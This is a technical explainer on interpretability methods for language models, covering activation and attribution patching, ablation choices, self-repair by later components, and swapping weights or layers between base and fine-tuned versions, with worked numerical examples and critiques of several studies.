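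How a researcher makes the failing run can change which components seem important. Zhang and Nanda compared two common methods. One adds random noise to the vectors of the key words, such as "Eiffel Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in", until the model no longer outputs the right city. The other replaces those words with similar ones, such as "Colosseum", which lead the model to a different answer.

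Zhang and Nanda used 145 pairs of facts to test GPT-2 XL, restoring groups of MLP blocks at the last token of the landmark's name. After noise, the effect peaked clearly in the early-middle layers, and the peak was two to five times as high as after word replacement. Noise could therefore have led a researcher to claim that the model recalls facts in those layers, but word replacement would have given much weaker evidence for this. In some arithmetic tasks, word replacement gave the sharper result.

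Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network in a state it never reaches on ordinary text. In the sentences about John and Mary, certain late heads copy the right name into the answer. On normal prompts, these heads gave "Mary" 58% of their attention. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, the heads kept the same pattern with the names reversed. After noise, they gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the earlier heads that direct them recovered 104% of the log-probability difference after word replacement but only 49% after noise. The noise had evidently disrupted more than the information about which name to choose.

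Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words whenever a suitable replacement exists. The choice of word also matters, because each replacement tests only the information it alters. Changing the second "John" revealed only one of the three heads that copy the name, while changing the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three with almost every technique.

Replacing words keeps both original runs normal, but the patched run still combines one component's activation from the donor with everything else from the recipient. The model may never produce that combination by itself. A useful control is to copy the same component's activation from another prompt that the model also gets wrong. If this also repairs the answer, the improvement probably comes from the disturbance rather than from information about the right answer.

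The problem is harder to spot when a researcher copies only one direction within a component's output, hoping to isolate a single piece of information. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that such a subspace patch can activate a pathway that is inactive in both runs. In a simple case, a component outputs two numbers, (1, 0) in the good run and (−1, 0) in the failing run. Later layers ignore the first number and would respond to the second, but the second is zero in both runs. Copying the whole output changes only the first number, so the answer doesn't change.

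Suppose the researcher copies only the part that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The two outputs differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding it to the failing run's output gives (0, 1). The second number is now active and the answer can change, even though this number was the same in both original runs. The researcher can detect this problem by comparing the result with a patch of the whole component.

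Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most researchers would accept. A direction that really carries information may include a part that does not affect later layers, so finding such a part is not enough reason to reject the direction. The disagreement matters less for recovery rates based on whole heads or blocks, because those patches do not select a direction.

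### Estimating patches instead of running them

Testing every component separately can be too expensive in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a few runs. The researcher saves the activations from both runs, then uses the gradient of the score in the failing run, which measures how quickly the score would change if each activation changed slightly. For a component with activation $a$, the estimate is

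$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot (a_{\text{good}} - a_{\text{failing}})$$

where *M* is the score and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all components at once. For the 60 examples above, this takes 120 ordinary runs and 60 backward passes instead of 8,640 patched runs.

The estimate assumes that the score keeps changing at its initial rate as the activation moves from its value in the failing run to its value in the good run. Suppose the score is the square of a single activation, which is 1 in the failing run and 3 in the good run. The initial rate of change is 2 and the activation increases by 2, so the estimated effect is 2 × 2 = 4, while the real effect is 9 − 1 = 8.

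Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured these errors in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects in each combination, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2 small, one head known to detect repeated words ranked 7th when they patched it but 27th by the estimate, which understated its effect by a factor of about 4.4. A researcher who tested only the top 20 estimates would have missed it.

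Most of the error came from how later layers respond to the change, so looking at the component alone could not predict it. Zhang and Wang correct for this by adding a term for the curvature of the score, meaning how its rate of change itself changes along the way:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{corrected}} = \hat{\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf{T}} H \delta$$

δ is the difference between the two activations, and *H* contains the second derivatives of the score. In the squared example, the extra term is 4, which brings the estimate to the true value of 8. In one task with Gemma-2-2B, the correction reduced the error from 7.4% to 0.6%. But in a task with Pythia-410M, it overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%. Splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18% but took about five times as much computation.

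A curvature term that is large relative to the original estimate is also a warning that the estimate may be unreliable. At the threshold Zhang and Wang recommend, this ratio flagged 40% of the components in Pythia-410M. The flagged components included 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half, but only about a third of the flagged estimates were that far off. A sensible search would therefore run real patches on the components with high estimates, the flagged components, and a random sample of the rest to see how many important components the estimates missed.

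## Removing components, and what redundancy hides

In ablation, the researcher overwrites a component's output with an uninformative value and records which answers change. Unlike patching, this can be done without a second run to supply the activations, but it is difficult to decide what counts as uninformative.

Suppose a component outputs 6 when a statement is true and 2 when it is false, and later layers use this number to choose between "True" and "False". On a true statement, the common methods replace the 6 as follows:

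| Ablation | Replacement value | In the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0 | What happens if the component adds nothing to the running sum? |
| Mean | Its average output over many inputs | 4 | What happens if it gives the same typical output every time? |
| Resample | Its output on another input, chosen at random | 6 or 2 | What happens if it responds to an unrelated input? |
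| Counterfactual | Its output on a matched twin | 2 | What happens if it responds to the edited input? |
| Optimal | The constant that best preserves the model's predictions | Found by training | How well can the model do without this component's information about the input? |

Counterfactual ablation is the same operation as patching from a failing run into a good one.

Zero may seem the most neutral choice, but here it is further from 6 than the value for a false statement is. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these methods on one scale. If *a* is the component's normal output and *m* is the midpoint between *a* and its output on the twin, a replacement value *v* has the dose

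$$\lambda = \frac{v-m}{a-m}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the distinction between the twins, and −1 gives it the twin's value. For the true statement, *a* is 6 and *m* is 4, so zero ablation has a dose of −2, which pushes the model towards "False" harder than a real false statement would. For a false statement, *a* is 2 and the dose is +2, which strengthens the answer "False". Zero ablation could therefore break many answers to true statements and none to false ones, although the component matters equally for both. The dose also varies between examples and becomes very large when the component's outputs on the twins are almost equal.

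In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson distinguish the damage done by deletion, which removes information the model needed, from the damage done by "spoofing", which inserts misleading information or a combination of values that did not occur in training. They designed optimal ablation to minimise spoofing. In GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing between John and Mary, optimal ablation of the median component damaged the model's predictions 11% as much as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. Since none of these replacement values carries information about the current input, the extra damage from the other methods must come from spoofing.

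Optimal ablation requires training a constant for each task. When a researcher has only a few dozen flipped examples, it is safer to fit the constant on other examples, so that it isn't tuned to the flips.

### Breaking a right answer and repairing a wrong one

If ablating a component makes a right answer wrong, either the model was using the component's output or the replacement value itself caused the error. Repeating the test with another type of ablation helps to distinguish the two.

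A repair is harder to interpret. The component may have been pushing the model towards the wrong answer, or the answers may have been so close that a random disturbance could have reversed them. Suppose ablating an irrelevant component shifts the right answer's lead by a normally distributed amount, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. If the right answer trails by 0.1 nats, about 42% of such ablations will put it in front. If it trails by 2 nats, about 0.003% will. The same disturbance would also break about 42% of the right answers that lead by 0.1 nats, so researchers should count breaks as well as repairs.

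A truly harmful component should shift the lead in the same direction on many similar examples, including those where the answer doesn't change. The two heads in GPT-2 small that work against the right name do this. But whether a component is harmful can depend on the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* by ablating heads, replacing their outputs with values from prompts containing three different names. Ablating one of the two harmful heads raised the right name's lead by 1.25. The gain was only 0.62 when they had already ablated an earlier head that helps direct attention to the right name. When they had instead ablated the main heads that copy the right name, ablating the harmful head lowered the lead by 0.27, so the head was useful in the damaged model.

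### Compensation by later components

Ablation can also miss very important components. Removing a component alters the input to all later ones, and their outputs may change in ways that offset the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

Each component adds its output to the running sum, so researchers can calculate how much a head contributes directly to the right token's score, apart from its influence on later components. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3.

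In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention block increased its contribution after they ablated an earlier one. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of the network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected of causing such backups.

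Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, repeated the test with single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. For many heads, later components compensated for the ablation, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the loss, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. An average such as 70% therefore can't correct the result for one flipped example.

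Part of the compensation is arithmetic. Before calculating the final scores, the model divides the running sum by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the division leaves the remaining contributions slightly larger. If the right token's score is 15 and this raises it by 2%, it gains 0.3, which offsets most of the loss from removing a head that contributed 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Rescaling the final sum matters less for flips than for scores because, apart from any fixed offsets, it widens the gap between two answers without changing which one leads.

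Another part of the compensation comes from components that oppose earlier ones. Suppose an early head adds 1.0 to the right answer's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often produced much of this opposing effect, and that these neurons differed between prompts.

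Ahmad and colleagues argue that most apparent backups are counterweights of this kind, already active before the ablation. They tested four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on true and false statements. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers set these neurons to several doses and measured the contribution of later components. A backup that switches on after a failure should stay flat until the signal becomes weak enough, while a counterweight should change in a straight line:

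$$E(\lambda) = E_0 + \gamma\lambda$$

Here *E* is the later component's contribution to the right answer, $E_0$ is its contribution at zero dose, and γ is negative for a counterweight. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well.

The researchers also tested GPT-2 small on choosing between John and Mary. Seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

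This is good evidence for counterweights in two narrow tasks. But in the four larger models, the researchers chose components whose weights already linked them to words about truth or falsity, and the results don't rule out backups that switch on elsewhere. Under either explanation, an answer that stays the same after an ablation may still have depended on the removed component in the intact model.

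### Removing components together

A researcher can expose a backup by removing it along with the component it replaces. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, did this for the heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name. Removing the three main heads lowered the right name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads identified in earlier research rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each one separately.

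They also held the eight backups at their original outputs while removing the main heads. The lead fell by another 0.57, which shows that the backups' response had been limiting the drop. This test is useful because it prevents the compensation but keeps the backups' original contribution.

Their search method measures how much a head's ablation effect grows after the main heads have gone:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ after the main heads} - \text{effect of removing } u \text{ alone}$$

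Ranking heads by growth placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, against 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. The method worked less well in 12 tests on other prompts and groups of heads. Growth was positively related to the amount of repair in 11 of them, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires the researcher to already know which main components to remove.

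Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that restoring the output of one of the main heads in a failing run raised the right name's lead by 2.58, while removing it from a good run lowered the lead by only 0.29. This pattern is expected when several parts can do the same work, and it resembles the case of two faults described earlier. However, three of the eight heads known as backups had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were present, so researchers can't assume that a head labelled a backup compensates in every test.

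Removing more components can do less harm. The accepted circuit for this task contains 26 heads, and replacing all of their outputs lowered the right name's lead by 4.75. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raised the lead when the circuit was intact but reduced it once the circuit's outputs had been replaced.

Researchers don't always find a backup for the components they remove. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. After removing the circuit found in each of four models, the researchers searched again and recovered almost none of the behaviour. They note that the search could have missed a backup spread over many more connections.

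### Estimating contributions from random ablations

Testing every pair of attention heads in GPT-2 small takes 10,296 ablations per example, and testing larger groups soon becomes impractical. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) proposed removing random groups of components and using regression to estimate each component's contribution, a method they call COAR (component attribution via regression).

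For one example, the researcher removes many random sets of components $A_1, \dots, A_k$ and records the margin *m* each time. Shah and colleagues define this margin as the right answer's score minus the highest score of any wrong answer, so it is positive when the model is right. They then choose a weight $w_j$ for each component and a constant *b* to minimise the squared prediction errors:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Bigl(m(A_i) - b - \sum_{j\notin A_i} w_j\Bigr)^2$$

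The inner sum covers the remaining components. A component with a positive weight tends to support the right answer on this example, and one with a negative weight tends to work against it.

Shah and colleagues removed a random 10% of the 2,306 components in an image classifier and repeated this 50,000 times. They used the results to predict margins after removing new random sets, and these predictions had an average correlation of 0.75 with the actual margins. Adding up the effects of removing each component alone gave a correlation of 0.52. In a larger classifier with 22,720 components, where they removed 5% at a time, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.34.

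Redundancy is easier to detect from the regression weights when the researcher removes more components at once. Suppose the right answer has a margin of 2 if at least one of two components is present, and −1 if both are missing. Removing either one alone has no effect. If each is missing at random half the time, the regression gives each a weight of 1.5. If each is missing 5% of the time, both are missing in only 0.25% of the runs, and each weight falls to 0.15. However, removing more components takes the model further from normal operation.

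A weighted sum also can't represent the rule that either component alone is enough. A regression fitted with half the components removed predicts a margin of −0.25 when both are absent, instead of −1. For a flipped example, the researcher should use the weights to choose a group of components, then remove that group to confirm the effect.

### Reworded arithmetic problems in three models

In *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), Han, Rizk and Santosh combined patching and ablation to study answers that flipped when they reworded a question. They reworded 677 GSM8K problems without changing the correct answers. They changed the characters' names in 341 problems and the format of the numbers in the other 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted an example as flipped only if the model got the original right and the reworded version wrong, so their rates exclude cases where rewording corrected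 a wrong answer.

| Model | All pairs | Changed names | Changed number format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These rates are high for edits that leave the mathematics unchanged. Some losses may come from the extraction rule, because a model given "5 dollars" may format its answer differently. Others may be near ties that a change of batch size would also have flipped.

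Han and colleagues also converted the running state after each layer into a provisional prediction. On average, the predictions for the original and the twin first differed at layer 9.1 in Mistral's flipped pairs and at layer 11.6 in its other pairs. The other two models showed smaller differences in the same direction. But changing the number format caused more flips than changing the name, and it may also make the predictions differ earlier. Comparing flipped and unflipped pairs within each type of edit would remove this confound.

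For each model, the researchers took the first 60 flipped examples and patched the original run's states into the reworded run. This corrected 43 examples in Llama-3, 3 in Mistral and none in Qwen. They concluded that Llama-3's failures pass through a narrow pathway, while those of the other two models are spread over many layers.

The low counts are surprising. If two prompts have the same number of tokens, copying the original states into every differing position at the input to the first layer undoes the rewording, as in Marín's experiment. This should restore nearly every answer in any model. Patching slightly later should also correct many examples, since little information from the changed words has reached the other tokens by then.

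Han and colleagues copied states at "diverging token positions", but a new name with a different number of tokens would misalign the two prompts, as "flight attendant" did in the earlier example. The three models also split text into tokens differently, so the same edit could keep the prompts aligned in one model and misalign them in another. This may partly explain the difference between 43, 3 and 0. The patch may also have come too late, because the analysis focuses on the position of the final answer, and the written working may already contain a mistake by then.

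A simple check would be to select twins of equal length and patch every differing position at the first layer's input. Until this patch restores nearly all the answers in all three models, the failures in Mistral and Qwen are weak evidence that the cause is spread out.

### When any layer counts as a repair

The researchers also set the output of each attention or MLP block to zero, one layer at a time. They counted an example as recovered if at least one layer corrected it. This gives each example many chances to recover. If every layer had a 2% chance of correcting the answer by accident, and the layers were independent, the chance of at least one success in 32 layers would be

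$$1 - (1-0.02)^{32} \approx 48\%$$

Zeroing attention blocks recovered 45% of the examples in Mistral and 40% in Qwen, while zeroing MLP blocks recovered 35% and 48%. These rates alone don't show that any block caused the errors.

The layers are not really independent, because an example that is nearly tied may respond to many of them. The average number of successful layers reveals this. The last column below shows the recovery rate that each average would produce if successes were independent and equally likely in every layer and example:

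| Model, MLP blocks | Recovered by at least one layer | Successful layers per example, including failures | Expected recovery if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (32 layers) | 35% | 0.78 | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | 48% | 2.15 | 89% |
| Llama-3-8B (32 layers) | 77% | 4.95 | 99% |

Actual recovery was lower in all three models, so the successes were concentrated in some of the examples. In Llama-3, each example that recovered did so at 6.5 different layers on average, which is hard to reconcile with a single narrow pathway. Either many layers contributed to the error, or many of these answers were so close to a tie that zeroing almost any block could correct them. Measuring the margins and counting how many right answers the same ablations broke would help distinguish these explanations.

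### Three types of failure from three models

Han and colleagues used the results to define three types of failure. They call failures localised if patching corrects more than half of them. If patching corrects fewer than a tenth, they call the failures distributed when zeroing attention blocks corrects more examples than zeroing MLP blocks, and entangled when the reverse is true. Only Llama-3's failures are localised, only Mistral's are distributed and only Qwen's are entangled. With one model for each type, there is no way to tell which properties belong to the type and which are peculiar to the model.

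The boundary between the last two types is also uncertain. In Qwen, zeroing MLP blocks corrected 29 of the 60 examples and zeroing attention blocks corrected 24. Both treatments used the same examples, so McNemar's test applies. Even if zeroing MLP blocks corrected every example that zeroing attention blocks did, the disagreements would split 5 to 0, for an exact two-sided *p*-value of 0.06. In Mistral, zeroing attention blocks corrected 27 examples and zeroing MLP blocks corrected 21. That difference would be significant only if the 27 included all 21.

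The researchers then tested whether the types predict how easily failures can be repaired. They tried fine-tuning selected layers, and they tried steering, which adds the average difference between the original and reworded runs to the model's states. Steering gave the best result in Llama-3 and Mistral and tied with fine-tuning in Qwen:

| Model | Type | Answers repaired by steering |
|---|---|---|
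| Llama-3-8B | Localised | 27 of 222 (12.2%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Entangled | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | Distributed | 16 of 305 (5.2%) |

The order agrees with the prediction, but the gap between Llama-3 and Qwen could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.09). The repairs are also modest, even in Llama-3, where patching had corrected 72% of the sample. A patch uses the right activations for each example, while steering applies one average correction to all of them, so steering can fail where patching succeeds. Llama-3's lost answers may also have had smaller margins, which would make them easier to repair by any method, whatever the type of failure.

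## Exchanging components between two versions of a model

When a model's answer to an unchanged prompt flips after an update, and noise doesn't explain the flip, the cause is in the weights. A researcher can look for it by copying components from one version into the other and checking which combinations reproduce the flip. The two versions should share an architecture and come from the same pretrained model, so that their heads and neurons still correspond.

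The researcher can move a component's activation or its weights from one version to the other, or swap a whole range of layers. These exchanges can give different results even in a tiny model. Suppose an update changed an early component A but not a later component B. B always outputs twice what A outputs, and the model answers correctly if B's output is above 4. A outputs 1 in the old version and 3 in the new one, so the update turned a wrong answer into a right one.

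| Moved from the new version into the old one | B's output | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | Wrong |
| A's activation | 6 | Right |
| A's weights | 6 | Right |
| B's activation | 6 | Right |
| B's weights | 2 | Wrong |
| All layers up to and including A | 6 | Right |
| All layers after A | 2 | Wrong |

Patching in B's activation repairs the answer because that activation already contains the effect of A. Exchanging B's weights changes nothing because they are the same in both versions. Activation patching therefore finds every point where the difference takes effect during the run, while exchanging weights or layers finds where the update changed the model.

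### Activations from one version in the other

As Zhou (2026) recounts in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Prakash and colleagues patched activations between models in 2024 to study a model fine-tuned on mathematics. They showed that fine-tuning had strengthened the base model's existing mechanism for tracking entities. The steps are the same as for patching within one model, except that the donor and the recipient are two versions running on the same prompt. The recipient's later layers finish the computation, and the researcher compares the output with those of both unpatched versions.

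The check on the code differs from the one for two prompts in one model, where copying the whole running state at the first layer's input transfers the entire difference. With two versions on one prompt, that copy should transfer almost nothing, because no layer has run yet. Copying the state after the last layer should transfer nearly everything, since only the final rescaling and the conversion into token scores remain.

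In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) patched single layers between Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. Using 80 pairs of replies in which human raters had preferred one, Chaudhury measured how much more probable the preferred reply became. Activations from the tuned model raised this probability most in the middle layers and had little effect in early and late layers. Chaudhury concludes that training on human preferences acts through a narrow group of layers around layer 8.

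The weak effect of the late layers is hard to explain. If the patch replaced the whole running state, a late patch should have carried over most of the difference between the models. Either the patch covered only part of the state, or the mixtures made by patching the middle layers favoured the preferred replies more than the tuned model did. A separate regression also picked out layer 8, but the layer's coefficient was negative, so the gain was smaller where the activations differed more. The paper describes the tuned model as trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies, so the result can't be credited to preference training in particular.

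A patch can also cover a few directions within the running state. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, asked Llama-3.1-8B 1,074 questions such as "What month is four months after June?" The model answered 36.3% correctly. Llama represents the numbers in such questions as positions around several circles. Fine-tuning one copy on the correct answers raised accuracy to 71.9%, and fine-tuning another only to make these circles more regular raised it to 73.3%.

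To test whether the tidier circles produced the better answers, Todd and colleagues copied only the parts of the activations that encode the circles into the original model. Accuracy rose only to 37.3%, and copying the same number of random directions did no better. Copying the 16 directions in which the two versions differed most recovered most of the gain. Training had therefore changed something else that mattered, even in the copy trained only on the circles. Without the patch, comparing the circles before and after training would have seemed to explain the improvement.

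### Copying the weights of one component

To test where the changed weights are, the researcher replaces one component's weights in the old version with those from the new version. The modified model then processes the whole prompt, and the researcher restores the old weights before testing the next component. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared this procedure with activation patching in pairs of base and instruction-tuned models.

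For an attention head, they copied the weights that form its queries (which determine what the head looks for) and the weights that produce its output. They left out the key and value weights because several heads can share them. For a neuron in an MLP block, they copied all its input weights and all the weights that add its output back to the running sum.

Sun and colleagues needed a score that works for free-form replies. They averaged the difference between the tuned model's internal states with and without an instruction, such as "write in capital letters". This gave one direction for each instruction, and the score *F* is how closely a model's state at a chosen layer matches that direction. The effect of a component *c* is the share of the gap between the two models that an exchange closes:

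$$E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{F_{\text{weights of }c} - F_{\text{base}}}{F_{\text{tuned}} - F_{\text{base}}}\right] \qquad E_a(c) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{F_{\text{activation of }c} - F_{\text{base}}}{F_{\text{tuned}} - F_{\text{base}}}\right]$$

The first term in each numerator is the base model's score with either the weights or the activation of *c* taken from the tuned model. In the example, A and B both have an activation effect of 100%, but the weight effect is 100% for A and zero for B.

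The real models showed a similar split. For the instruction to write in capitals, activation patching in Llama-3.2-3B mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers and neurons near them. Weight copying picked out neurons in early layers, and the two lists had little overlap.

Sun and colleagues then tested groups of components. Ablating a few of the heads found by activation patching badly damaged the model's ability to follow the instruction, but restoring those heads in the base model recovered little of it. Ablating the neurons found by weight copying did more damage, and restoring them recovered much more. The researchers conclude that early neurons carry much of what the training changed, and that the middle heads collect this information and pass it on.

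They also traced the inputs of the 20 most important heads back to earlier neurons. On average across six kinds of instruction, about 35% of the traced neurons were among those they had already found by copying weights. This supports the proposed route, but the two searches are not independent, because both tend to pick out neurons whose weights changed a lot.

Part of the difference in depth may also come from the methods. A patched activation includes everything earlier layers contributed to it, which favours later components. A component with copied weights still receives the base model's inputs. This hardly matters in the first layers, where the inputs are nearly the same in both versions, but it can hide the importance of a later component. The tests on groups suggest that the early neurons matter, but the update may still have made useful changes in late layers where the weight effect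 is low.

Testing every neuron in the 3-billion-parameter model took about 25 hours for each kind of instruction. Sun and colleagues also estimated the effects from gradients, as in attribution patching, by multiplying each weight's change by the score's sensitivity to that weight. This took six seconds and found 80% of the 1,000 most important neurons. In a 13-billion-parameter model, the estimate took 28 seconds instead of 20 days but found only 49% of the top 1,000.

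### Swapping whole ranges of layers

The researcher can also build a hybrid from layers 1 to *n* of one version and the remaining layers of the other. Raising *n* one layer at a time shows where the behaviour switches, and repeating the test with the versions reversed checks the result. Running the hybrid is the same as copying the whole running state at layer *n*, in every position, from the first version into the second, except that the final conversion into token scores may come from a different version.

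In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used these swaps to study three speech recognition models during fine-tuning on Chinese dialects. At some learning rates, the models became much worse within the first few updates and then recovered. The researchers combined the pretrained model with each of the first ten checkpoints, at every boundary and in both directions.

The hybrids made many errors when the checkpoint came from the worst part of the collapse. The depth at which the two versions fit together worst differed between models and from one update to the next. By the tenth update, the curves were generally smoother and the mismatch was smaller. At the highest learning rate, where the models never fully recovered, no particular range of pretrained layers could restore recognition.

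These results are evidence against a single vulnerable layer. They don't show exactly where the damage was, because a hybrid can also fail when its two halves no longer work together, even if each half works in the model it came from. Wang and colleagues therefore describe their finding as incompatibility between checkpoints.

Layer swaps can give more specific results when one version performs well and the other badly. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested whether models could judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." He measured this with *d′*, which describes how well a model's scores separate true statements from false ones. It is zero at chance and negative if false statements tend to get higher scores for "True" than true ones. In Apertus, a model with 32 layers, supervised fine-tuning raised *d′* from −0.87 to 4.15, the maximum for this test.

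When Laubrock replaced the first 8 layers of the fine-tuned Apertus with the base model's, *d′* stayed at 4.15. It fell to 1.33 with 12 base layers and to −0.94 with 16. The weights that the improvement depends on are therefore mostly in layers 9 to 16. Replacing the base model's first 8 layers with fine-tuned ones raised *d′* to 1.21, and replacing the first 12 raised it to 4.15. The first 8 layers therefore contributed something too, even though replacing them in the fine-tuned model had not lowered *d′*.

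Laubrock also copied states at selected token positions. In another model, OLMo 2, copying the fine-tuned model's states for the statement itself into the base model transferred 82% of the improvement at layer 12, but only 33% at layer 16 and none from layer 20 onward. Over the same layers, the states at positions after the statement became the main source of the improvement, transferring 97% at layer 16. A researcher who patched only layer 20 would have missed that fine-tuning had changed how the model encodes the statement.

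### Late layers that depend on early ones

An exchange can fail because the new component needs inputs that only its own version supplies. Suppose a researcher divides two versions into early and late layers and measures the right answer's margin in all four combinations:

| | Old late layers | New late layers | Effect of the new late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old early layers** | −2.0 | −1.2 | +0.8 |
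| **New early layers** | −1.4 | +1.0 | +2.4 |

Only the complete new version answers correctly. The new late layers add 2.4 when they follow the new early layers, but only 0.8 when they follow the old ones. Someone who studied only the new version would attribute all 2.4 to the late layers, although two-thirds of it depends on changes in the early layers. The same thing happens in Pearl's example of a patient whose drug worked only in combination with aspirin.

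Zhou measures this dependence with a difference in differences. If *Y*(early, late) is the margin for a combination, then

$$\Delta_{\text{old}} = Y(\text{old},\text{new}) - Y(\text{old},\text{old})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = Y(\text{new},\text{new}) - Y(\text{new},\text{old})$$

$$C = \Delta_{\text{new}} - \Delta_{\text{old}}$$

Here, *C* is 2.4 − 0.8 = 1.6. The total change of 3.0 is the sum of 0.6 from the new early layers alone, 0.8 from the new late layers alone, and 1.6 that appears only when both are present. If *C* is near zero, the late layers work about equally well after either version's early layers.

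To find test cases, Zhou let the base and fine-tuned versions continue the same prompt, always choosing the most probable token, until their choices first differed. The margin is the score of the fine-tuned version's token minus the score of the base version's token, in nats. The late layers were roughly the last 40% of the model.

| Comparison | Effect after the base model's early layers | Effect after the fine-tuned model's early layers | *C* |
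|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, on mathematics prompts | +3.43 | +3.28 | −0.15 |
| Average of five instruction-tuned models | +0.76 | +2.44 | +1.68 |

OpenMath2 is a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics. Its late layers strongly favoured its own tokens, even when they received the state of a model without this training. The five instruction-tuned models depended much more on their own early layers, and *C* was positive in all of them. A large effect in the late layers therefore doesn't show whether those layers can work without the rest of the update.

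Zhou also compared seven published descendants of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,400 prompts. *C* ranged from −0.54 for OpenMath2 to +2.20 for the last stage of Tulu, an instruction-tuned model. It was close to zero for models trained further on computer code or biomedical text, so additional training doesn't always make *C* positive. But the models differ in their data, training methods and many other respects, so the comparison can't show which difference affects *C*.

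Zhou isolated one possible cause in a controlled experiment, fine-tuning copies of two base models to answer in one of four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. Half of the copies learned from ordinary requests for the format, and the other half from invented codes such as "::DAX::". Both halves had the same problems, correct replies and number of updates. Compared with ordinary requests, the codes raised *C* by 5.56 in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the difference was positive in all six pairs of training runs.

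Zhou suggests that the base models already recognise a request for JSON in their early layers, but have to learn what a code means before their late layers can act on it. This fits the results, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Measuring only the score of the correct token, without subtracting a competing one, reduced the difference for Qwen to 2.15, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 5.05. The codes increased dependence on the early layers, but *C* was still negative in two of Llama's three runs with codes.

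The size of *C* also depends on the test cases chosen. At random later disagreements, it was 56% as large as at the first disagreement, so the values at the first disagreement don't describe the average token. In all five instruction-tuned models, *C* was positive at every boundary from 40% of the depth to the last layer, though it was smaller near the end.

### Effects that only the hybrid shows

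Training never exposes the late layers of one version to the outputs of another version's early layers. A hybrid of the two can therefore behave in ways that neither original does, much as a patch within one model can create a combination of activations that doesn't occur naturally.

Laubrock asked models whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Some hybrids, which combined layers from a model's base and fine-tuned versions, scored higher or lower than both versions. On summaries of textbook chapters, the base version of Apertus had a *d′* (a measure of how well it told the two kinds of text apart) of 0.43, and the fine-tuned version had −0.04. A hybrid with the first 8 layers from the fine-tuned version and the rest from the base had a *d′* of −0.50. When only the first layer came from the fine-tuned version, *d′* was 0.73. In all, 6 of 18 Apertus hybrids and 4 of 18 OLMo 2 hybrids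 were reliably outside the range of the two originals.

Dividing such a result by the difference between the original models would make the first of these hybrids seem to transfer about 200% of the effect of fine-tuning. Some of that must come from the combination itself, because those layers can't contain more than 100% of the change.

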